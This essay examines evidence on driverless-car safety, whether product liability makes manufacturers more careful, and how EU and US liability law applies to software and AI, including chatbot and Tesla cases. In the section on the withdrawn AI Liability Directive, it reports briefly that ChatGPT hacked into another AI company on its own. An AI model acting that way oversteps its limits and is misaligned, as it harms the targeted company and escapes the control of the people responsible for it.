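In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They took the human rates from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, and sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study by Kusano's group, at 7.1 million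 miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks.

Waymo has continued the comparison with the same methods. It reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. It adjusts the human figures to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, and to account for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people never report to the police.

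Those figures come from the company, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers, reached a similar result using a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until mid-2025, federal rules made driverless-car companies report even trivial contact, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

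| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The San Francisco comparison is rough too, because the human figures cover Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo mostly did not drive. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not then use, but they could not fully match the remaining roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer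 people who could be injured. IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

None of these limits seems large enough to explain the whole difference, and insurance records also show a difference in the same direction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers overall, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models with modern safety features. The study did not depend on anyone's judgement about what a reasonable person would report to the police.

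Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars meet a limit on fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles. At the human rate in their data, about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had none about one time in three. By the $3/n$ bound, the record is compatible with nearly three times the human rate. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately. Its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumed no deaths and a system that stayed the same. Most of Waymo's analysis pools every version of its software, since separating them would leave too few miles for each. Years of good driving in the pooled data could therefore mask the effect of a bad update for a while.

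Waymo's miles also aren't evidence that other companies' cars are safe. Its former rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for Teoh and colleagues to count, but they compared crash rates only for Waymo because it was the company that published the necessary mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and so covers every company that files reports. However, this method can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

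Exposure made the cars easier to judge partly because officials let them drive before anyone had proved them safe, and because the victims, the company and the public could survive a typical crash. But Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023, and each crash led to the end of a programme. A system whose first serious failure might kill thousands of people cannot build up a record this way. Exposure also does not help much with failures that nobody counts. A chatbot could hold a billion conversations about medicines without anyone learning how often its advice made people ill.

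## Has liability for defective products made manufacturers more careful?

American courts have spent decades deciding whether products are defective without a test written in advance, so product liability offers the longest record of a loose outcome rule in practice. Lawsuits multiplied in several industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers looked for a matching fall in accidents and mostly found none, but regulators and wary customers already helped keep the products they studied safe.

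### How a court decides that a product is defective

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A can of tuna with a nail in it has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the maker's design. A medicine sold without a reasonable warning about heart attacks has a warning defect. A product built exactly as planned has a design defect if the plan was needlessly dangerous. Design defects have the highest stakes, because a flaw in the plan affects every unit the company has sold.

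Courts have used two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The second test weighs the design's risk against its usefulness. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, describe a lawn chair whose folding mechanism cuts off a woman's finger as she sits down. A jury can tell without an expert that the chair is more dangerous than people expect. But ordinary users have no particular expectations about how an engine's software should handle corrupted memory. California's supreme court let injured people rely on consumer expectations in 1978, then ruled in 1994 that cases needing expert testimony must use the second test.

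The risk-utility test usually depends on whether the manufacturer could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that would prevent $100 in expected accident losses. A saw sold without that guard looks defective, but it would be hard to fault the maker for leaving out the guard if it cost $150. The injured person's lawyers generally have to propose the safer design against which the product is judged.

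These liability rules don't specify how long a chainsaw company must test a saw. The two sides produce the evidence later, during a lawsuit. Each can demand the other's documents, including test results, internal memos and rejected designs. Each also hires experts, and the judge decides whether their methods are sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony. An engineer choosing a design therefore has to guess which alternative the plaintiff's expert will propose years later.

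Proving a defect can take a lot of work when the suspect part is software, as the case of Jean Bookout's Toyota shows. In September 2007 her 2005 Camry sped out of control as she left an Oklahoma highway, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Their lawyers blamed the electronic throttle, while Toyota blamed the driver. NASA engineers had already spent ten months examining Toyota's throttles for the road-safety regulator, and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that would explain such crashes.

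Starting in January 2012, Michael Barr, a software engineer working for people suing Toyota, led a team of seven engineers who read the source code in a secure room in Maryland. Barr's report of April 2013 ran to more than 750 pages. The team found that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the task controlling the throttle and leave the throttle open, and that the car's backup systems would not reliably detect this. They could show that this failure was possible but not that it had happened to Bookout, because it would have left no trace once the engine was off. In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

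This was a far closer inspection than any routine test of a car, which supports Shavell's argument that courts can look harder because they look at fewer cases. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and one family could hardly have paid for such an examination if many other people had not been suing Toyota too. The effect of the lawsuits is also hard to isolate. Toyota started making brake-override systems, which cut engine power when a driver presses both pedals, standard on its new cars in 2010, but by then it was facing recalls, bad publicity and a federal investigation as well as lawsuits.

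### When lawsuits multiplied

In their 2010 article, Polinsky and Shavell argued that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already bring about. Customers can abandon a product they think is unsafe. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, even though a government study later found that the drivers were at fault. Polinsky and Shavell then reviewed every statistical study they could find of liability's effect on accidents, including studies of three widely sold products.

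Liability claims and legal defence cost makers of small private aircraft $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin separately looked for a resulting improvement in safety and found none. Martin compared trends in fatal accidents over 1950–69, before strict liability reached the industry, and 1970–89. Accidents fell in both periods, but more slowly in the second.

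That is weaker evidence than it looks. Progress often slows once engineers have fixed the easiest problems, so the trend might have flattened anyway. The accident rate also depends on the age of the planes people fly. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that liability costs had reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%, leaving pilots with older planes, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% over 1981–2000. The average plane in use could therefore have become more dangerous even if new planes were getting safer.

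John Graham tested whether car deaths fell as manufacturers' liability grew between 1950 and 1988. He measured liability by counting reported court cases about how well cars protect people in a crash, and found no detectable effect on the death rate. He also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a collision. Ford changed the tank after heavy publicity and under pressure from the regulator. Graham concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements he examined, though it had sometimes brought them about sooner. Speeding up an improvement still counts as constraint, since a lawsuit that led to a safer fuel tank two years earlier would prevent burns during those years.

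Richard Manning's study of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus is the most direct of the three, because it covers the product itself as well as the lawsuits. Manufacturers faced an average of two suits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Liability raised its price twentyfold, and Manning estimated that over a million fewer preschool children were vaccinated.

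Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability probably adds little safety to widely sold products where regulation and market pressure are strong. Because the liability system is expensive to run, they doubted it was worthwhile for many such products. They thought the case for liability was stronger for products that sell in small numbers, such as a local firm's space heater, because journalists and regulators are less likely to notice a problem.

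### The argument over the evidence

Goldberg and Zipursky replied that the studies could not support this conclusion. In their view, the research on aircraft, cars and vaccines measured the effect of moving from negligence law, under which careless manufacturers already had to pay, to broader liability for defects. None of the studies examined a system in which injured customers could not sue at all.

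Polinsky and Shavell called this objection implausible in their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. They argued that if negligence law had made firms take precautions, a stricter law should have made them take more, and accidents should have fallen. But this assumes that firms had not already taken all the worthwhile precautions. The hypothetical builder choosing between spending 2 million and 10 million on testing would run no extra tests if its exposure rose from 150 million to 800 million, yet it would stop testing altogether if liability were abolished. Real companies can adjust their precautions more gradually, so the rejoinder has some force, but it does not make up for the missing comparison.

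The two sides also disagreed about how far these products resemble others. Goldberg and Zipursky pointed out that an aircraft maker has to keep its planes from crashing to sell any, whatever the law requires, and that biology and drug regulation limit how a company can redesign a vaccine. Polinsky and Shavell answered that manufacturers can still make planes harder to stall, and can choose between different forms of a virus when designing a vaccine. Both points are fair, and Polinsky and Shavell had already conceded in their original article that liability might improve safety more for the average widely sold product than for these three.

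A harder problem is that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation affect one another. A lawsuit may uncover documents that lead a newspaper to investigate, and its reporting may then prompt a recall. In such cases, researchers cannot isolate liability's effect by subtracting the effects of the press and the regulator. Polinsky and Shavell thought that what lawsuits uncover mattered little for popular products, whose faults tend to come to light anyway. But that can take years. Goldberg and Zipursky noted that defective Firestone tyres had probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.

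In 1983 George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large firms and found that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often could not tell what changes the law required. Polinsky and Shavell set such surveys aside because they do not measure accidents, and noted that two business surveys in consecutive years had produced very different results. That is a good reason for caution. But whether liability constrains manufacturers depends partly on how it affects their design decisions, and national accident figures are a crude measure of that.

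Better studies could in principle settle all of these disagreements about evidence, but accident figures could not settle the dispute over what liability is for. Goldberg and Zipursky think that a person burned by a toaster should be able to hold its maker to account if the maker unreasonably neglected the risk of fire. A citizen can sue even though she cannot force a regulator to act on her behalf. On Goldberg and Zipursky's view, a right to sue may be worth having even if it never changes how products are designed. Polinsky and Shavell mostly considered measurable costs and benefits, and questioned how much justice is done when an insurer pays.

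Scholars disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Goldberg and Zipursky argued that thin evidence is no reason to discard an established body of law. Polinsky and Shavell objected that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and said that judges and scholars had assumed its benefits from the start. Whichever side is right, the extra liability probably had a small effect on manufacturers in these industries, and the effect of liability as a whole is unknown.

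### When liability ended

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 gave researchers a cleaner test by ending manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Before the act, people could sue a company over a plane it had built in the 1930s. The average small aircraft was over 24 years old, so the law immediately freed manufacturers from liability for most of the fleet.

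Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to study how owners behave. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it has already built, but once the plane turns 18, its owner can no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer after a crash. A sudden change in accidents at that age should therefore reflect what owners and pilots do.

The study followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and made two main comparisons. The first was between planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the law. The second used only the years after 1994 and followed models as their planes reached 18. In both, accidents fell by about 11% when liability ended. In the first comparison, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell from about 0.74% to 0.66%. As expected, the effect disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had passed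 in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 15%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The journal version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), reached the same conclusion, and Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports the journal version's estimate as 13.6%.

Exempting manufacturers from liability could reduce accidents because compensation works like insurance. Owners have slightly less reason to avoid a crash if somebody else will pay for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Helland and Tabarrok found that owners retired more of their exempt planes, reducing the share in active use by about 5%, and flew the rest much less at night. To study precautions, they looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, since the planes involved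 should be closer to a random sample. In those crashes, pilots of exempt planes were more likely to be wearing seat belts and to have filed flight plans.

Part of the improvement therefore came from less flying rather than safer flying, because the study measured a plane's chance of an accident per year, not per hour in the air. The figures on flying time are also rough and cover only two or three years after the law took effect.

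The study holds the manufacturer's work constant by design, so it cannot show that liability made manufacturers careless or had no effect on them. New planes still carried 18 years of liability after 1994, so their makers kept much of their reason to build them well. The result does show that making a manufacturer pay can lead its customers to take less care, which matters most for products whose safety depends heavily on the user.

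The same law provides some of the best evidence that liability does constrain manufacturers, though not by making them more careful. Sales of small aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 ten years later, and Cessna stopped making most of its propeller planes in 1986. Its chief executive said production would resume if the liability rules improved, and Cessna started building the planes again soon after Congress changed the rules. Companies lobbying for legal protection had every reason to exaggerate, and other things also affected sales, but a company does not reopen a production line just to support a lobbying claim. Liability had kept new planes off the market, and many pilots responded by flying old ones.

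### How liability treats new products

Liability may lead firms to withdraw products, which is a particular danger for new ones. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, calls liability's overall record mixed. In research with Michael Moore, he found that companies spent more on research and development as their liability costs rose from a low level, but less once those costs became very high relative to sales. Moderate liability seems to encourage firms to improve their products, while severe liability seems to encourage them to leave the market. Viscusi cautions that it is hard to tell cause from effect, and research spending is only a rough sign of safety.

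The same research found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs for their size. Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, but new products may also contain more undiscovered faults, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. His experiments are more persuasive. He asked state judges to choose, on behalf of a drug company, between two drugs used in medical scans. The old one killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that a company gets less blame for a familiar danger.

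In liability cases, juries can also punish manufacturers for the kind of checking that an outcome rule should encourage. A jury once ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over a minivan door latch. The company had calculated that a change costing $100,000 in retooling and 50 cents per vehicle was not worthwhile, and the plaintiffs' lawyers presented the calculation as evidence of callousness. In one of Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors penalised a company for weighing costs against lives even when it had used the regulator's own method and value for a life. A manufacturer that expects this may still run its tests but avoid recording what it decided and why, which leaves its engineers and anyone who investigates the next accident with less to learn from.

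The damage can also spread beyond the company that made the product. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), studied medical implants after a wave of lawsuits around 1990. When the maker of a failed jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers showed no significant change. DuPont could give up this tiny market at almost no cost, but implant makers could not easily replace the materials. Because patents measure invention, not safety, the study does not show how many of the lost implants would have been dangerous.

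### From aircraft and vaccines to new technologies

The three main sceptical studies concern products that faced other strong checks. Federal officials certify aircraft designs and investigate every civil crash, vaccines go through clinical trials, and carmakers must meet detailed safety standards. The studies therefore estimate what liability added to those checks, rather than what it would do for a product that nobody inspects before it goes on sale. Polinsky and Shavell themselves wrote that liability would undoubtedly contribute more to safety without regulation.

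A new technology may well be in that position, because its regulator may have no test for it yet and its first customers have no accident record to consult. By the sceptics' own reasoning, liability is then more needed to make manufacturers careful, but whether it can do so is less certain. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a lawnmower shield that stops the blades from throwing stones. If buyers and regulators don't realise how useful the shield is, the manufacturer might still fit one for fear of a lawsuit. But a court may fail to see the shield's value for the same reason that buyers and regulators did.

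Many harms that customers overlook are also ones that courts handle badly. An illness that appears twenty years later does little to hurt sales in the meantime, and it is just as hard to trace to a manufacturer in a lawsuit. Liability is more necessary in such cases because other checks are absent, but their absence doesn't make it more effective.

Liability should add the most where a harm is easy to trace but customers have little reason to care about it, and the clearest example is injury to strangers. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger there because a company doesn't lose the business of people who were never its customers. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car did not choose the car and could not have paid extra for a safer one. The police will usually record the collision, and the car's data may show what its software did. A manufacturer with enough money to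 lose therefore has good reason to worry about injuring pedestrians even before a regulator has written a test. The studies of pilots, drivers and vaccinated children provide little evidence of how strongly manufacturers would respond to this liability, because most of the people at risk were using the product themselves.

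## How does product liability work when the product is software or AI?

Software can hurt people without leaving evidence they could show a court, and the company that wrote it usually holds the records. The European Union rewrote its product liability law partly to deal with this problem. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Products already on the market before that date stay under the old law unless somebody substantially modifies them, and a software update can count as a substantial modification.

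### What the new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software among products. Its recitals, the explanatory preamble, add that this applies whether the program runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Volunteers who give away open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for damage caused by defects in that code.

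Information is not a product, so the directive does not make a publisher liable for bad advice in an e-book. An AI system that gives the same advice is harder to classify. The program is a product, but its developer could argue that its answer is only information, and national courts will have to decide whether it is.

People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. They cannot claim solely for financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, and businesses cannot claim for their own losses.

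A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. But courts must now consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. They must also consider when the manufacturer gave up control of the product, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates.

### One fire under two laws

Suppose Marta pays a small company €9 a month for an AI program that runs her heating and appliances from the company's servers. In the fourth month, the company releases an update. A week later, while she is asleep, an electric heater comes on beneath her drying laundry and sets it alight. The fire burns her hands and destroys furniture worth €20,000.

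Under the 1985 directive, Marta might lose before anyone looked at the program, because the meaning of "product" was uncertain and the company could argue that it had sold her a service. Under the new directive, the program is a product. She has to prove her injuries and losses under either law, though the old one did not cover the first €500 of property damage.

Next, Marta needs evidence. The 1985 directive had no rule on disclosure, so her access to the company's records would depend on her country's courts. Under the new directive, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a fire investigator's report that the fire started at the heater. The court must then order the company to hand over relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The evidence could include the program's command logs and the test results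 for the update. The company may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in a form she can understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the program was defective.

If the company does comply, Marta still has to prove the defect. Under the old law, she might have to pay an expert to explain why a neural network switched on a heater, and then convince the court that the explanation was highly probable. Courts had already made proof somewhat easier. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof of a fault in that device. In 2017 the same court let national judges infer a vaccine's defect from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

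The new directive goes further and gives Marta three other ways to establish a presumption of defect:

- She can show that the program broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect people from this kind of damage.
- She can show that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.
- She can show that a defect is likely and that proving it fully would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex. She doesn't have to explain the AI's inner workings to show that the difficulty exists.

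The third could decide many AI cases. Suppose the judge concludes from the logs that there is a 65% chance the update was faulty. A court that required 90% certainty would dismiss the claim under the old law, but it could presume the defect under the new one.

Marta must also show that the defect caused the fire. Once she has shown a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. A fire would qualify if the program had turned on an unattended heater. If the link is less typical, she can again rely on the excessive difficulty of proving it and show only that the defect is a likely cause.

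Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product first went on the market. This might have been the company's best defence, because the update came months later. The new directive removes that defence for software the manufacturer still controls, and for cases where the manufacturer failed to supply an update the product needed to stay safe.

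The company can rebut any of the presumptions. A log showing that Marta had turned on the heater from her phone would probably defeat her claim. So Marta still formally bears the burden of proof, but the company now needs good records to defend itself. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Jones Day, reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden in practice.

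### Where the check comes from

The presumption based on a safety requirement adds a regulator's existing check to a loose outcome rule. Suppose the law required home-automation software to record every command, and Marta's program kept no record. The recitals give missing logs of this kind as an example of a breach that leads to a presumption of defect. Marta would not have to work out what a reasonably safe program would have done, because her program could be compared with the logging requirement. Duties under the EU's AI Act could work the same way where they are meant to prevent the injury in question.

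Under the directive, breaching a legal requirement counts against a manufacturer, but compliance exempts it from liability only if obeying the law is what made the product defective. A company that has passed every required test therefore still has a reason to run another if its engineers suspect a fault.

The arrangement gives claimants much less help where regulators have written no rules, as is common with new technologies. Claimants could still rely on an obvious malfunction, but the recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes, and few AI failures are that obvious. A program's dangerous answer may sound exactly like a good one. The claimant must then rely on disclosure and the presumption for complex cases.

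Disclosure covers only evidence the defendant has. A company that never tested how its program handles heaters has no bad results to hand over, which could discourage testing. But without tests, the company would struggle to rebut a presumption of defect. Which effect is stronger will depend on how readily judges accept that a case is excessively difficult, and Jones Day notes that the directive doesn't define the phrase.

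Easier proof should make builders liable for more of the harm they cause, but some may not have the money to pay. The directive forbids caps on liability but doesn't require insurance, so Marta could win and still collect little from a small company. If a larger manufacturer had built the program into a heater, she could sue both firms for the full amount. To encourage innovation, the directive allows the manufacturer to agree not to recover its payment from a small software supplier. Such an agreement gives the supplier less reason to be careful but gives the manufacturer more reason to check the software before using it.

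### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence matters most for new systems because people know least about how those systems fail. By contrast, manufacturers have decades of experience with kettles and rarely discover a new way for one to injure someone.

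Courts judge the defence by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not by what the company's own engineers knew. Builders therefore have a reason to follow outside research, since a paper that exposes a weakness in their model may rule out the defence. If a company still controls its software after the sale, the relevant period continues, so the company can't rely indefinitely on what people knew at launch.

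What counts as discovering a defect is less clear. In 2001 an English court applied the 1985 directive to patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For part of the period, no test could identify the infected bags, but the defence failed because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that knows its model sometimes invents facts could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular false answer. The defence would mainly protect developers from liability for kinds of failure that no one had yet recognised.

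The directive's recitals seem to narrow the defence further for AI. Under them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the defence contains no exception for such products. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the articles, so courts will have to reconcile the two.

The defence weakens the incentive to look for unknown kinds of failure, which is some of the most valuable safety work on a new system. A developer that discovers a new danger can no longer call it undiscoverable. Abolishing the defence would fix this, but it would also make companies pay for harms they could not have prevented, and some might withdraw useful products. According to Jones Day, Finland's draft law leaves the defence out, while Sweden and Germany propose to keep it, citing predictable insurance prices and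 incentives to innovate.

### The law on the eve of its start

A directive binds governments, and an injured person generally can't use it against a company until national law puts it into effect. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to do this. In June, Jones Day found that only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries had published drafts. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. Marta's rights may therefore depend for a while on where she lives.

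Nobody can yet measure how the directive affects products, but Jones Day reports that insurers are already accounting for the greater liability in their premiums and setting additional requirements for manufacturers that want cover. If those requirements concern testing rather than paperwork, they could constrain builders before the first court judgment.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which can cover some losses that product liability leaves out. For instance, a job applicant might sue an employer who carelessly chose an AI system that discriminated against her. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because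 it foresaw no agreement.

Recent incidents have revived the idea. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. A company could not claim compensation for such an attack under the new product liability directive, because only individuals can claim. The directive also exempts a manufacturer that proves it had neither marketed the system nor put it into service, so some accidents during testing could be excluded. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about these gaps and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parliament's centrist parties over whether to bring the rules back.

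### The American chatbot cases

American plaintiffs already have broad access to a company's documents, but they have had to show that a chatbot is a product. The leading case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had used the company's app, Character.AI, to talk with AI characters. The company argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred her claims.

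In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", and that she also allowed claims against Google for its alleged role in developing the technology. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The European recitals make a similar distinction between software and information. This distinction may be hard to maintain when the alleged design fault is a tendency to say harmful things. Law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more suits, which might ultimately fail or might overwhelm the AI industry.

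Garcia's case never reached a jury. ABC 17 News reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed she had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The families may have received substantial compensation, but other developers learned little about what a court would consider a safe chatbot.

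Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed the company had defectively designed ChatGPT and failed to warn of its dangers. Many similar suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026, including eight by state attorneys general. A California court is handling many of the private cases together.

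The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A court can compare the product with the company's own promises, which partly solves the problem of finding a standard. But a company can meet that standard by promising less, without changing the product.

Harm is also difficult to trace to a chatbot because a person's decision comes between the conversation and the injury. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

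### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and found the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible. McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida in April 2019 with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

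Under the new European directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced when a third party contributed to the damage. If a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation and could try to recover McGee's share from him. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, which made up most of the damages against Tesla in Florida.

The case also shows how much plaintiffs depend on a company's records. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have certain crash data, but an outside researcher recovered the data, and the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025. A European court could presume a defect if a manufacturer failed to disclose such data, but only if someone found out that the data existed.

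The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $130 million. They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a coalition of business groups objects to a legal duty to adopt car features that are not yet standard. If the court accepts that objection, manufacturers will have less reason to move ahead of their competitors on safety, but if the court rejects it, they will have to guess which unusual features a jury might later require.

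### A suit to stop development

According to Swenson, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to prevent a catastrophe by stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

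The harm that the complaint describes is far larger than any company's assets, which is a serious economic argument for acting early. An order to stop would take effect while the company still had something to lose.

However, a judge would have no accident to examine and no agreed test to apply when deciding how much risk is unlawful. Unless the order were a permanent ban, the judge would also have to specify what the companies must show before they could resume, which would mean writing a verification procedure. Before any of this, the plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money or property through the practice they challenge, as this law requires of private parties.

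### Did the lawsuits change the products?

Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections for young users after families sued them. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes, but other pressures were growing at the same time.

| Date | Lawsuits | Changes to products | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new protections for minors | National press coverage |
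| May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI on the 26th | OpenAI says the same day that parental controls are coming | National press coverage |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls on the 29th | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry on the 11th; Senate hearing on the 16th |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says on the 29th that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | California enacts a law on companion chatbots on the 13th |
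| January 2026 | Garcia's case settles | | |

The lawsuits, or the news of them, very probably determined when the companies first announced new protections, but it is less certain that they led the companies to develop those protections. Neither company could have designed them in a day, and Character.AI said that a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line was already in place. Each company may have started work when it learned of a death, or when it first expected a lawsuit. If it started because it expected a lawsuit, liability would have constrained it before anyone filed a complaint.

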